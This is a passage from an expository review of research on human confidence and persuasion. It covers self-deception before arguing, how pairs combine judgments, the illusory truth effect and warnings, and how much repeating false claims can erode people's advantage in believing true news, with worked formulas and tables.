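Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. For example, an adviser who is 90 percent sure of one stock and 55 percent sure of another might seem more expert than one who is always 80 percent sure. Varying confidence is a reasonable sign of knowledge, since an expert should be able to tell easy predictions from hard ones. But an adviser can vary it at random to seem expert, so a listener still needs to check whether the adviser's more confident predictions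 are right more often.

### Speakers who persuade themselves first

The theory of Thomas and McFadyen requires people to express about as much confidence as their evidence justifies. People can break this rule sincerely as well as by lying. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have argued that people deceive themselves partly to persuade others. Someone who believes their own exaggeration doesn't have to keep two versions of the facts in mind and is less likely to show the hesitation that might give a liar away.

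Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tested this with a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. Everyone then did two tasks for money, which were to estimate their own score accurately and to write an essay convincing strangers that they had done well. Half estimated their score first and half wrote the essay first, and nobody knew what the second task was until they had finished the first.

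In the online study of about 600 people, those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates of their scores, although the two groups had done equally well. They still underestimated their scores by 0.6 of a question on average, compared with 1.4 for the others. In a laboratory study of 100 students, those who wrote first overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, and those who estimated first underestimated them by 1.6.

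Some participants could choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. In the laboratory, people about to write the essay chose questions on which they had done 12 percentage points better than on the whole quiz. Online, they chose a fair sample, while people about to estimate their scores chose questions they were more likely to have got wrong, perhaps to check answers they doubted. In both settings, the people preparing to persuade saw the more flattering results.

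The evidence that this extra confidence made them more persuasive is weaker. Readers of the essays guessed higher scores for participants who wrote first, by about half a question online and about one question in the laboratory, though the laboratory difference was not reliable. Soldà and colleagues combined the participants from both studies who chose their own feedback, and estimate that a participant's belief that their score is one question higher raises a reader's guess by 0.63 questions. The estimate was not reliable in the online study alone.

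For this calculation, the researchers assumed that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writers' confidence, an assumption they call restrictive. People who had just tried to estimate their scores accurately might have written more modest essays for reasons other than their confidence. Those who wrote first gave their estimates afterwards, so writing the essay could have raised their confidence.

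An earlier experiment, which Soldà and colleagues describe, avoids both problems. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured people's beliefs before any interviews took place. People who expected a face-to-face interview, in which they would try to convince others that they had scored in the top half of their group, were more overconfident than those who did not. The researchers also gave people noisy information about their performance, so luck made some more confident than others, and this extra confidence made them more persuasive.

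If people can become more confident just because they are about to argue for something, even a sincere speaker's confidence is a less reliable guide to the evidence than it seems. Listeners can't solve this problem by looking for signs of lying.

### When is a less able partner worth listening to?

Groups have to combine several people's judgments, and a study by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) has shaped much of the research on how confidence helps them do this. In the study, pairs of people decided which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd target, and talked to each other to reach a joint answer.

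In Bahrami and colleagues' model, each person gets a noisy impression of the difference between the displays. The true difference is d, and the spread of a person's noise is σ. That person's sensitivity is s = 1/σ, so less noise means greater sensitivity. People can't share their impressions directly, but they can say how confident they are. The model defines this confidence as the impression divided by σ, positive for one display and negative for the other. The pair adds the two values and chooses a display according to the sign of the total.

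The first person's confidence averages d × s₁, the second's averages d × s₂, and each varies around its average with a spread of 1. If the noise is independent, their sum averages d(s₁ + s₂) and has a spread of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If s₁ belongs to the more sensitive person, the pair does better than that person alone when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than s₁, which means

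s₂ > (√2 − 1) × s₁ ≈ 0.41 × s₁

Adding a weaker partner helps only if their sensitivity is at least about 41 percent of the stronger partner's. A stronger partner with a sensitivity of 1, for example, might judge a particular difference between the displays correctly 84 percent of the time alone.

- With a partner whose sensitivity is 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.8/√2, or 1.27, and it is right about 90 percent of the time.
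- With a partner whose sensitivity is 0.2, the pair's sensitivity is 1.2/√2, or 0.85, and it is right about 80 percent of the time.

The first pair gains about six points by talking. In the second, the better observer would do better to ignore the other person.

Adding a poor observer's information can harm a pair's performance because each person's confidence is on their own scale. A person with very noisy vision feels sure about as often as a person with sharp vision, and the pair gives these feelings equal weight. If the pair weighted each impression by its reliability, its sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's. In the second case it would be 1.02, a slight gain instead of a loss.

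This is also why the rule worked so well for Ava and Ben. Their confidence was calibrated, so "60 percent sure" meant the same thing from either of them. In Bahrami's model, the same words can stand for good evidence from one person and bad evidence from another.

Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, reports that the experiments broadly fit this picture. Pairs with similar ability did better than either member alone, and pairs with very different ability did worse than their better member. A later analysis of the conversations found that pairs gained more if they came to use the same expressions for confidence, as we would expect if they need a shared scale.

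Discussion can also correct some of the errors that confidence causes. Bang and colleagues compared discussion with a rule that always takes the more confident person's answer. Discussion did no better than the rule for pairs of similar ability, but it did better for pairs of different ability, possibly because the abler partner could overrule the other when they were confident but wrong.

### What if most people are wrong?

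Bahrami's model assumes that people's errors are random and independent, but on some questions nearly everyone makes the same mistake. For example, Lima, in Peru, is east of Miami, but most people think it is west because they picture South America directly below North America.

Koriat argues that people are more confident in answers that most others would also choose, whether or not those answers are true. In his account, a person answering a question samples a few clues from a pool shared by people with similar experience. They choose the answer that most of the clues support and feel more confident the more the clues agree.

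Suppose that 70 percent of the clues in the pool favour answer A and that each person samples three. About 78 percent of people will draw at least two clues for A and choose it. Those whose three clues all agree will feel sure, and 93 percent of them will choose A, compared with 70 percent of those whose clues are split. Confident people are therefore more likely to be right if A is true. If A is false, only 7 percent of them are right, compared with 30 percent of the unsure ones.

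If these people work in pairs that follow the surer member, and toss a coin when two equally sure members disagree, about 84 percent of the pairs will choose A. Pairing makes the majority's answer more common whether or not it is true, so it raises accuracy from 78 to 84 percent when A is true and lowers it from 22 to 16 percent when A is false.

Koriat tested this with 40 pairs of students who compared the lengths of irregular lines, and another 40 who answered true-or-false geography questions. He included some questions that most people get right and others that most people get wrong. The geography results were:

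| | Alone, before discussion | Joint answer | Alone, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions most people get right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Questions most people get wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

Discussion made people more accurate on the first kind of question and less accurate on the second, and part of the change remained when they answered alone again. The experiment with lines showed the same pattern. In both experiments, people were more confident in the joint answer than in their own earlier answers, even on questions where discussion had made them less accurate.

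Koriat deliberately chose the misleading questions and thinks they are fairly rare among those people normally face, so these figures don't imply that discussion does as much harm as good in everyday life. In ongoing research he mentions, however, people couldn't tell misleading questions from the other kind, even after a warning that most people get some of the questions wrong.

### Do arguments matter more than confidence?

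Trouche, Sander and Mercier argued in 2014 that groups reason well because of the arguments people exchange, and that confidence matters less. They used problems with provable answers, such as the widget problem. According to Koriat's summary, many people who heard a good argument against their answer switched to the correct one, however confident they had been. Groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when someone else was more confident in a wrong one.

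If this held for discussion in general, arguments should have helped Koriat's pairs on the misleading questions. His results support only half of the claim. Confidence only partly determined the joint answers. When the two students disagreed, the joint answer followed the more confident student 58 percent of the time for lines and 65 percent for geography, where chance would give 50. Discussion itself also had an effect, since in about a tenth of the geography trials on which both students had started with the same answer, they talked each other into the opposite one.

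But it shifted answers in the same direction as confidence. Joint answers were more accurate than the more confident students' answers on questions that most people get right, and less accurate on misleading questions. The students could give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and their partners had much the same clues and couldn't check. One student supported a judgment about two lines by counting their segments, which sounds like a good argument but doesn't establish which line is longer.

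The important factor seems to be whether listeners can verify an argument once they hear it. Koriat cites work by Laughlin and Ellis showing that for a group to adopt a correct answer, the person who has it must understand it and be willing and able to explain it, and the others must know enough to follow the explanation. The widget problem meets these conditions for most adults. The question of whether Lima is west of Miami would meet them if someone produced a map.

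Confidence still matters when answers can be proved. Koriat cites a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which confident members had more influence on such problems too, and one by Aramovich and Larson in which confidence affected the discussion beyond its link with accuracy. In work by Pulford and colleagues, better-informed partners won more often with shapes, which gave people little to discuss, than with faces, which they described in detail. The researchers take this to mean that people rely more on confidence when reasons are hard to state. But the face task was also harder and had nine options instead of two, so either difference could explain the result.

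Cues that have little to do with a good argument may help it persuade. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had mock juries consider two opposing scientific experts, one with stronger research. Jurors who favoured the stronger research were more persuasive when they also talked about things like the experts' credentials, and their juries were more likely to reach the verdict that research supported. The researchers suggest that such comments win over jurors who can't or don't want to assess the science. They didn't assign jurors to make the comments, so more persuasive people may have made more of them.

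## Do knowledge, reflection and warnings protect people?

People rely less on a speaker's confidence when they can check the argument for themselves. But in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in false statements when people knew the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that people who knew a claim was false would ignore how familiar it felt. The researchers compared obscure statements with ones that most people could judge from general knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth." They assessed what people knew using existing data on general knowledge and a multiple-choice test at the end of the experiment.

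### Does knowledge come before familiarity?

Someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean might still call "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" true if it feels right and they don't stop to think. Fazio and colleagues compared two models of this error. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the relevant fact and answer correctly if they find it. They rely on how easy the statement feels to process only if they don't. In the fluency-first model, people may answer "true" straight away because the statement feels easy to process, and they search their memory only if they haven't already answered this way.

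Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that they answer "true" because the statement feels easy, and G the chance that they guess "true" when neither happens. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, give the chance of a "true" answer under each model:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G | (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G |
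| Fluency first | F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G | F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G |

Discernment is the chance that people call a true statement "true" minus the chance that they call a false one "true". It equals K if knowledge comes first and (1 − F)K if fluency does. Repetition raises F, so people say "true" more often in both models. Their discernment stays the same in the knowledge-first model but falls in the fluency-first model, even if they hear true and false statements equally often.

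Suppose K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Both models then predict that "true" answers to true statements will rise from 80 to 84 percent. For false statements, the knowledge-first model predicts a rise from 20 to 24 percent, and the fluency-first model predicts a rise from 20 to 36 percent. The best way to tell the models apart is therefore to repeat statements that people know to be false.

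The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data and the knowledge-first model did not. But Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair because Fazio's version of the knowledge-first model assumed that people are equally likely to use what they know whether a statement is true or false. The statement that a glider is an airplane without an engine matches what people remember, but when they read the same thing about a helicopter, they have to recall the fact about gliders and notice the mismatch. When Shechter and Klauer allowed K, the probability of using knowledge, to be lower for false statements, the two models did about equally well on seven older datasets. Schmidt and Heck made a similar change and found that the knowledge-first model then fitted Fazio's data, with K at about 0.68 for known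 truths and 0.26 for known falsehoods.

Shechter and Klauer also ran two new experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and blatant falsehoods, half of which they had seen before. The effect of repetition was d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but no version of the fluency-first model did.

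Repetition may also have had less effect on blatant falsehoods because participants could answer only "true" or "false". It might have increased underlying belief by the same amount for all three kinds of statement without pushing many people over the threshold for calling an absurd claim true. The experiment counts against this particular fluency-first model, but it doesn't show that knowledge blocks the effect of repetition.

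In the second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement, either a helpful one, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not," or an irrelevant one. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true from false but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time neither fit well. Repetition also raised belief in true statements more than in false ones, which neither model predicts.

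Schmidt and Heck's three experiments give a more mixed picture. Participants judged known and obscure trivia, and the researchers varied the share of true statements between groups to test whether this affected only people's guessing. Averaged across the six groups, the percentages of "true" answers were:

| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 77% | 81% |
| Known, false | 21% | 31% |
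| Obscure, true | 53% | 61% |
| Obscure, false | 41% | 51% |

Repetition increased belief in known falsehoods about as much as in obscure ones. For known statements, it reduced the gap in belief between true and false ones from about 56 points to 50, as the fluency-first model predicts. But Schmidt and Heck couldn't reject a knowledge-first model in which people have less usable knowledge about false statements than about true ones.

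Which comes first is therefore still an open question, although Shechter and Klauer's experiments favour knowledge. Even after repetition, people called known falsehoods true much less often than obscure ones, which matters more in practice. Repetition can still increase belief in a known falsehood, however.

### What if the claim contradicts a strong belief?

People might resist repeated claims more if they care about the subject. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Americans who accepted the scientific account of climate change. They compared claims typical of climate scientists with claims typical of climate skeptics, and the average ratings on a six-point scale were:

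| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' claims, first experiment (47 people) | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Skeptics' claims, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Scientists' claims, second experiment (110 people) | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Skeptics' claims, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 |

In the second experiment, seeing a skeptic's claim once before was enough to make it seem about as true as a scientist's claim that was new. Among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, repetition also raised belief in skeptics' claims from 2.97 to 3.50. The effect remained when the researchers counted only claims that each participant had identified as skeptical.

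The study shows that repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who disagree with its general message. It doesn't show that the participants came to believe things they knew to be false. Half of the skeptics' claims in the first experiment were true, and people can recognise which side a claim supports without knowing whether it is correct.

### What happens when people judge a claim straight away?

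Repetition affects belief much less when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect in these experiments was 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.23). The average was 0.42 when people did an unrelated task at first exposure and 0.47 when they only read or listened.

These averages come from different experiments, which also differed in other ways. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues made a closer comparison in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, with two experiments that differed almost only in what participants did when they first saw the claims. Each person saw 60 claims about invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of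 those claims and 60 new ones.

In the first experiment, 527 people only read the claims when they first saw them. They later rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones, and an advertising label made no reliable difference. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it. Their later ratings of repeated and new claims didn't reliably differ, and they rated claims from advertising as slightly less true than the other repeated claims.

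Bell and colleagues considered two explanations. People who judge each claim may remember some of their verdicts and use them later, or they may form an impression of how trustworthy the whole list is and trust familiar claims accordingly. If people relied on an overall impression, they should have rated repeated claims lower when most of the list was advertising than when most of it was science. The researchers found no reliable sign of this. The slightly lower ratings for advertising suggest instead that people sometimes remembered their verdicts on particular claims.

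The brands didn't exist, so the study can't show whether judging claims early made people better at telling true from false. Removing the effect of repetition makes people less likely to believe a repeated claim, whether it is true or false.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, used true and false statements, including the false claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Rating the truth of statements when first encountering them eliminated the effect of repetition, but only when people had relevant knowledge. It did not protect them against obscure falsehoods, such as the British Psychological Society's example that Garfield was the twenty-first US president (he was the twentieth). According to the Society's account, the researchers think people may need a nudge to compare a claim with what they already know.

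This seems to conflict with Bell's result, since nobody could have known anything about brands that didn't exist. Bell's participants may have remembered their earlier verdicts because so little time had passed, but neither study settles the question. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) ran two experiments with news headlines and 575 people. Judging accuracy first also reduced the effect there, so the reduction isn't limited to trivia and product claims.

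### Is it too late to think carefully afterwards?

When people first meet a claim, it is a good time to check it against anything relevant they know, because repetition hasn't yet made it familiar. They may also remember their verdict. By the second encounter, the claim is easier to process. People who try to judge it carefully then have to work out how much of its plausibility comes from having seen it before, and they are poor at noticing this influence.

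Giving people more time when they later judge a statement doesn't seem to help. In the meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.42 when people had five seconds or less to judge each statement, 0.27 when they had a longer fixed time, and 0.37 when they had no time limit, but these differences were not reliable. The effect was larger when people first saw a statement for more than five seconds, although this result partly depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data. More time with a claim may just make it more familiar unless people use the time to ask whether it is true.

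Trying harder is different from having more time, however, and it can weaken the effect of repetition. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) asked 113 students to judge statements either spontaneously or carefully. Half of each group also had to remember a string of letters while judging. Among students who judged carefully without the letters to remember, repeated statements scored 1.03 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale. The gap averaged about 1.6 points in the other three groups. Careful thought therefore reduced the effect by roughly a third, but only when people could give the task their full attention.

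A second experiment, with 62 students, varied the text's colour contrast instead of repeating statements. Students who judged carefully and had nothing to remember rated the easily read statements as less true than the others. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that these students noticed that the colours might bias them and overcorrected. The study was small, and the evidence that contrast affects belief is weak. But the result illustrates a risk of careful thought, since someone who distrusts a statement because it is easy to read is still letting something irrelevant affect their judgment. The researchers didn't record which statements were true, so they couldn't tell whether careful judges were more accurate in either experiment.

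Judging a claim early doesn't protect people for long. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit disappears after about two days, which fits Nadarevic and Erdfelder's experiment, where the effect of repetition returned after a week. People may forget their verdict while the statement still feels familiar. But memory of particular verdicts can't fully explain the protection, because early judgment reduces the effect even when researchers account for whether people remember the statements.

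### Are able or motivated people harder to influence?

People with greater cognitive ability are less likely to believe misinformation in general, according to research that Ye and colleagues cite, but repetition affects them about as much as anyone else. Someone can be good at telling true claims from false ones and still find both kinds more believable the second time.

Studies have mostly found that a more reflective thinking style does not reduce the effect of repetition on belief. Garcia-Marques and colleagues cite two studies in which the effect was no smaller for people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). Jiang and colleagues cite others that found no difference between better and worse critical reasoners.

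These null results are fairly weak evidence because measures of each person's susceptibility to repetition are noisy. In Orchinik and colleagues' main experiment, more reflective people seemed to adjust more to an environment where most claims were false. More reflective people are also more likely to distrust forecasters who sound too sure. They may be better at deciding when to trust a cue, but there is little sign that they are generally immune to repetition.

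Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help either. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two experiments in which Brashier and her colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus. They mentioned the bonus only once in the first experiment and people might have forgotten it, so they gave repeated reminders in the second. The bonus made no difference in either experiment, and analytic thinkers responded to it no better than others.

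A sum larger than a dollar might have more effect, but money can only help people who know what to do differently. Someone who doesn't realise that a claim seems true because they have seen it before may try hard to be accurate and still give the same answer.

### Do general warnings work?

Many experimenters tell participants that some of the statements are false. In the meta-analysis, the average effect of repetition was 0.34 when people received this warning before first exposure and 0.44 when they did not. The average was 0.38 when people were warned before the final judgment and 0.37 when they were not. Neither difference was reliable after adjusting for other features of the experiments.

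Ye and colleagues' analysis is not a strong test of warnings. They counted participants as warned if the instructions said that half of the statements were false, a sentence participants may barely have noticed. Many articles didn't say whether there had been a warning, so the researchers had to estimate this for 162 of the 366 effect sizes at the exposure phase and 259 at the test phase. They also excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, which would have included some of the most direct tests.

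Individual experiments give more reason to think a clear early warning helps. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that warning people before the first exposure reduced the effect of repetition without eliminating it, but warning them just before the final judgment did not reduce it. Petrocelli's students also benefited more from learning about an unreliable author before reading the statements than afterwards.

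Ye and colleagues suggest that warnings may add little when people are already judging whether each statement is true, so averaging these cases with others could hide the benefit of warnings. Warnings may work mainly by prompting people to judge truth for themselves. If so, they should help least with obscure claims, because people have nothing to compare them with.

### Is it better to say which claims are false?

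A general warning doesn't identify which claims to doubt, so at best it makes people rely less on familiarity. It may also make them more suspicious of true claims. Telling people that a particular claim is false seems to have a much larger effect.

In the meta-analysis, the average effect of repetition was 0.43 for statements with no indication of whether they were true. It was 0.70 for statements that came with a sign that they were true and −0.18 for those with a sign that they were false, which means people believed the latter less when they were repeated than when they were new. The signs appeared during the initial exposure and not at the final judgment, so people could benefit only if they remembered something of what they had learned.

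Ye and colleagues also compared different ways of indicating that a statement was false:

| How people learned that a statement was false | Estimate | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the whole exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| A label | 0.04 | 5 |

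These estimates make more sense as changes from the effect for statements with no such sign than as effect sizes in their own right, which is how the article presents them. Four of the five are far below the overall average of −0.18, and the label estimate is based on too few results to raise the average to that level. If they are changes, delayed feedback turned an effect of about 0.43 into one of about −0.69, while labels left it almost unchanged.

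Either way, delayed feedback appears to work much better than labels, but this comparison is based on only seven results for delayed feedback and five for labels, and the experiments differed in other ways. Ye and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. It is too early to conclude that delaying a correction makes it more effective, especially with only two results for immediate feedback.

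The wording of labels may explain why they worked so poorly on average. Ye and colleagues cite research in which labeling a claim as disputed by fact-checkers had little effect, but labeling it "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. A disputed claim could still be true, so the vaguer label gives people less reason to reject it. In Bell's first experiment, the label "Advertising" made no reliable difference, and an advertisement can also be accurate.

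A correction has to mention the false claim, which could make the claim more familiar. Ye and colleagues conclude from recent research that this is less of a danger than people once feared, and that corrections can work without strengthening belief in the claim. But corrections require someone to know which claims are false and tell the people who heard them. If that person is wrong, the same method will turn people against true claims.

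### Can people undo persuasion by thinking again?

After a month of hearing a campaign's claims, people will still find them familiar when they reconsider what they believe. In the experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, repeated statements had a clear advantage even among students who judged them carefully and without distraction.

This evidence is somewhat indirect because most participants in these experiments first judged the claims after exposure, rather than revisiting a conclusion they had already reached. People who revisit a conclusion might do better if they remember why they reached it, or worse if they want to be consistent.

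It would be more useful to ask people for their judgment before the campaign begins and record it. Making the judgment gives some protection at first, and the record would still show their original view after that protection faded. When they reconsider, they also need something to check the claims against, such as a reference book or a correction that identifies the false ones, because thinking harder about an obscure claim gives them little information for judging it.

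## How far can these effects cancel the advantage of true claims?

People judging an obscure claim may have little to go on besides how familiar it sounds. With most claims, they also have some idea whether the content fits what they know, which tends to favour true claims. To work out how far repetition could offset this advantage, we first need to estimate how much more people believe true claims than false ones before any repetition.

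### How much more do people believe true claims?

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) compared honest and dishonest messages in four experiments with 4,607 people. In two experiments the writers tried to persuade readers of a claim, and in the other two they tried to catch readers' attention. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other. A separate group then rated the messages.

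Messages written to be true persuaded more than messages written to be false. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, adds that the false messages often lowered readers' belief in the claim. Writers who were free to choose mostly wrote true ones.

These conditions favoured honest messages. Someone told to argue from falsehoods may choose less persuasive ones than a practised propagandist would. The researchers also didn't vary how often readers saw a message or who it came from, so the experiments show how honest messages do against dishonest ones when both get the same treatment.

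The best source for the size of the advantage is Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. It combined 303 effects from experiments in which 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some false. On average, people rated true items as more accurate than false ones by d = 1.12 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and the difference was in this direction in 298 of the 303 estimates.

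It helps to turn this into a probability. Pick one rating of a true item and one rating of a false item at random. If ratings follow bell curves, the difference between the two averages d and has a spread of √2, so

chance that the true item gets the higher rating = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 1.12 the chance is about 79 percent. A separate analysis of 256,337 judgments by Americans gives a similar impression. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found that people classified about 68 percent of headlines correctly, where guessing would give 50.

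The figure of 1.12 could be too high for everyday reading. Most of the false items came from fact-checking websites and may have been easier to spot than the average falsehood. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. People in those studies were worse at telling true from false and erred by believing too much, whereas in the full set of studies people erred slightly towards doubt. Asking people about accuracy may also make them more careful than they are when scrolling. Most of the news people see is true, so some participants had probably seen the true stories before. If so, familiarity accounts for part of the 1.12.

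In some situations, true claims have almost no advantage over false ones. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two short videos, one describing a real story from the *New York Times* and one describing a news event they had made up. Viewers earned money for correctly judging which videos were true. They believed 56 percent of the true videos and 52 percent of the false ones, a d of about 0.1. Viewers have very little to check when a stranger describes an unfamiliar event.

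The students had expected viewers to believe 67 percent of their true videos and 51 percent of their false ones. They overestimated how much telling the truth would help, and this seems to have discouraged lying. In a further experiment, students chose which kind of video to record, and a false one paid double. When they were paid only if a viewer believed them, 33 percent lied, compared with 81 percent when they were paid either way. So people who want to persuade may make fewer false claims than they would if they knew how little telling the truth helps them to be believed.

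### What does lopsided repetition take away?

Let D be the advantage that true claims get from their content and R the amount by which repetition raises a claim's rating, both measured in units of the spread of ratings. Suppose that people meet a share p(T) of the true claims repeatedly and a share p(F) of the false ones. Repetition then raises the average rating of true claims by R × p(T) and that of false claims by R × p(F). Subtracting one from the other gives

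net discernment ≈ D + R × [p(T) − p(F)]

The term in square brackets is the exposure gap. It is 1 if people repeatedly see every true claim and no false ones, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if they repeatedly see equal shares of true and false claims.

For R we can use the pooled estimates from Ye and colleagues, which are 0.37 overall and 0.17 for news headlines. The table also includes claims so obscure that their content gives an advantage of only 0.2, an invented figure.

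| Advantage from content (D) | Effect of repetition (R) | Exposure gap | Net discernment | Chance that a true item outrates a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.49 | 85% |
| 1.12 | 0.37 | 0 | 1.12 | 79% |
| 1.12 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.75 | 70% |
| 1.12 | 0.17 | −1 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | −1 | −0.17 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | −1 | 0.03 | 51% |

Repeating every false news item and no true one removes about a third of the advantage of true news, or about 15 percent with the headline estimate. Repetition can't remove the whole advantage, because with an R of 0.37 that would take an exposure gap of about −3, and the gap can't go below −1.

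Repetition can cancel the advantage of true claims much more easily when the claims are obscure. If content gives true claims an advantage of 0.2, that advantage disappears at an exposure gap of −0.54, for example when people repeatedly see 74 percent of the false claims and 20 percent of the true ones. If the gap is wider than that, people rate the false claims higher on average. For something like the students' videos, a gap of about −0.27 would be enough to cancel the advantage.

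The right value of R for news is unclear. Calvillo and Smelter found effects of 0.33 and 0.38 for headlines that people had first rated for interest, well above the pooled 0.17. People scrolling through a feed probably judge whether a story is interesting more often than whether it is true, so the loss for headlines may be closer to a third than to 15 percent.

Repeating true and false claims equally often leaves the advantage of true claims almost intact. If people see half of the true claims and half of the false ones repeatedly, they will sometimes compare a repeated false claim with a true one they are seeing for the first time. This variation adds R² × ½ × ½, or about 0.03, to a variance of 1. It reduces the advantage from 1.12 to 1.10 and the chance of a higher rating for the true item from 78.6 to 78.2 percent. If people see every claim repeatedly, there is no extra variation.

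All of these cases assume a single earlier encounter. Each further one adds less. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, 27 exposures raised ratings about twice as much as one did. If R doubled to 0.74 and only false news were repeated, net discernment would be 0.38 and the chance would be 61 percent. On these figures, true news would keep a slight advantage even if false news were repeated many times.

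### Is it legitimate to add the two effects?

The formula adds numbers from different sets of experiments, and both numbers depend on the spread researchers divided by. Pfänder and Altay counted every rating as an observation, so their spread is probably that of single ratings. Studies of repetition often use the spread of people's averages, which is narrower and makes the effect look larger. In the data behind *An overview of TED*, for example, repetition raises ratings by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by a spread based on people's averages gives an effect of about 0.70. If single ratings had a spread of 0.3 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.27. Subtracting 0.37 from 1.12 therefore probably overstates the loss.

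A study that measures both effects on the same people avoids this problem. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied content moderators, who review problematic posts for technology companies, and members of the public in India and the Philippines. Participants rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines at each stage were true. The last two columns below apply the formula to the results, assuming that people had seen all of the false headlines before and none of the true ones.

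| Participants | True minus false | Repeated minus new | Gap left | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators, first experiment (199) | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 15% |
| Moderators, second experiment (134) | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 15% |
| Public, Philippines (610) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Public, India (512) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 39% |

The losses range from 15 to 39 percent, close to the 15 and 33 percent from combining the two meta-analyses. The agreement is partly luck, since the pooled figures could easily have been off in either direction, but it suggests that the formula gives the right order of magnitude for news. Repetition had a similar effect in both samples of the public and in the first experiment with moderators, and a somewhat smaller effect in the second. The groups differed more in how well they could tell true headlines from false ones to begin with, and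 the losses were largest in the groups that were worst at this.

The formula also assumes that repetition raises belief in true and false claims by the same amount. Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference in any of their samples, but their margins of error are wide. In the first experiment with moderators, repetition could have raised belief in false headlines by as much as 0.13 more than belief in true ones, which is larger than its average effect.

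If the amounts do differ, R needs a separate value for each kind of claim:

net discernment ≈ D + R(T) × p(T) − R(F) × p(F)

Ye and colleagues estimate the effect of repetition at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that repeating everything would raise the advantage of true statements from 1.12 to 1.25. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments with well-known facts, equal repetition instead narrowed the gap between true and false statements from 56 percentage points to 50. Neither result is firm enough to replace the simpler assumption, but together they suggest that equal repetition might change the advantage by about a tenth in either direction.

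Sultan and colleagues tested a related assumption with real headlines, using signal detection theory to measure how well people tell true from false separately from how readily they call anything true. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call the first truth sensitivity and the second a threshold. In six studies that asked people which headlines they had seen before, familiarity made people much more likely to answer "true" but had no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false.

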